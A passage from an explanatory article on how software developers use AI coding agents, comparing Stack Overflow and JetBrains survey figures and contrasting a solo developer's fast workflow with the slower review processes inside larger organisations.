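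The two surveys asked different people, so their results can't be joined into one trend. Stack Overflow's April respondents included students and academic researchers. In Stack Overflow's annual survey that summer, 17.2% of developers used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, found that 4% of employed developers used none at work. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's respondents are volunteers who mostly hear of the survey through the site. The Stack Overflow survey's wording also changed in 2026.

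Developers vary widely in how much code they hand over to AI, according to JetBrains figures reported in ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026). On average, developers said that agents had written about 47% of their code in the previous month entirely on their own. About 22% put the share above 80%, and a similar proportion wrote no code without AI help. People who mainly use C or C++ wrote an average of 38% of their code without AI help. Developers with at least six years' experience were more likely than beginners to leave over 80% of their code to agents.

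The different timelines that Ball describes depend partly on how much people have used the latest models. Some have used fewer than a hundred thousand tokens and decided that agents can't write code, while others have used billions in a week and think agents write code better than people do. Ball expects the first group to catch up within months.

That may be right about the models, since trying one takes an afternoon, but getting a whole organisation to change is slower. In the JetBrains survey, 54% of developers in small organisations said that more than 80% of their colleagues used AI, compared with 37% in large ones. ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) reports that over half of technical managers in small organisations were satisfied with the return on their AI spending, against 34% in large ones. A better model also won't help much with a team like one Ball mentions,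 which is so sceptical of AI that it refuses to have anything in its code that would help agents.

### Why Willison is an unusual case

Willison is his own manager, and Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that this spares him many of the demands other developers face. He finds his job "a lot more fulfilling" with AI because he can finish projects alone that would once have needed a small team. In the Stack Overflow survey, only 10.5% of respondents were freelancers or sole proprietors, and many of them presumably have clients to satisfy.

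Willison avoids most of the delays that cancel out the gain elsewhere. He can review a change to Datasette and merge it the same evening, and he decides for himself how much checking it needs. He can publish it as an alpha, so users know to expect problems. If a project turns out badly, he can drop it without having to explain why. He can also announce releases to his blog's readers, which makes it easier to find users.

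Willison still has to judge the results, and agents don't give him more hours for that. But he doesn't have to wait for permission, so he can spend those hours on the software. His experience is therefore a good guide to what an expert can do with agents when nobody else slows the work down, but not to how much more a company will produce after buying the same tools.

"Transformed beyond recognition" fairly describes how Willison and the heaviest users now write code. It fits much less well at one company Ball heard about, where a programmer has to justify even a fix for a small annoyance and get the pull request approved. That programmer has ten pull requests ready to merge and keeps updating them to match everyone else's changes while waiting for a reviewer.
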